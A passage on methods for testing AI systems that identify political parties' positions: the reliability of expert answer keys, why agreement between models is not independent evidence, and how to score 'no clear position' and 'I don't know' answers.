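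**Publishing the key's error.** Testers who use expert ratings can report how closely the ratings from two halves of the panel correlate, and the ceiling this puts on an AI's score. Corti and Siraj instead use agreement between their three models as a sign of reliability. This agreement can help identify sentences that are hard to score, but it doesn't measure the error in the expert ratings. Different models' scores also aren't independent. On four of the six issues that Benoit and colleagues studied, different models agreed with one another about as closely as each agreed with its own repeat scores. If each model had made its own characteristic mistakes, agreement between models should have been lower.

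An AI's score can depend on whether the tester counts questions on which a party has no clear position. Suppose the answer key lists the party's position on 80 of 100 questions and marks the other 20 "no clear position". One AI always names a position and gets 64 of the 80 right. Another gets only 58 of the 80 right, but correctly answers "no clear position" on the other 20. If the tester drops those 20 questions, the first AI wins by 80% to 72.5%. If the tester includes them, the second wins by 78% to 64%. Including them gives voters a more useful result, because they need to know when a party hasn't taken a position.

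This works only if the key records that a party has no position. A manifesto can show that the programme itself takes no position, but a missing expert rating can't show that the party has none. "I don't know" needs a separate category because it describes the AI's knowledge, not the party's policy. A tester could give it no marks but report it separately from wrong answers, so readers can distinguish an AI that says it doesn't know from one that makes up a policy.
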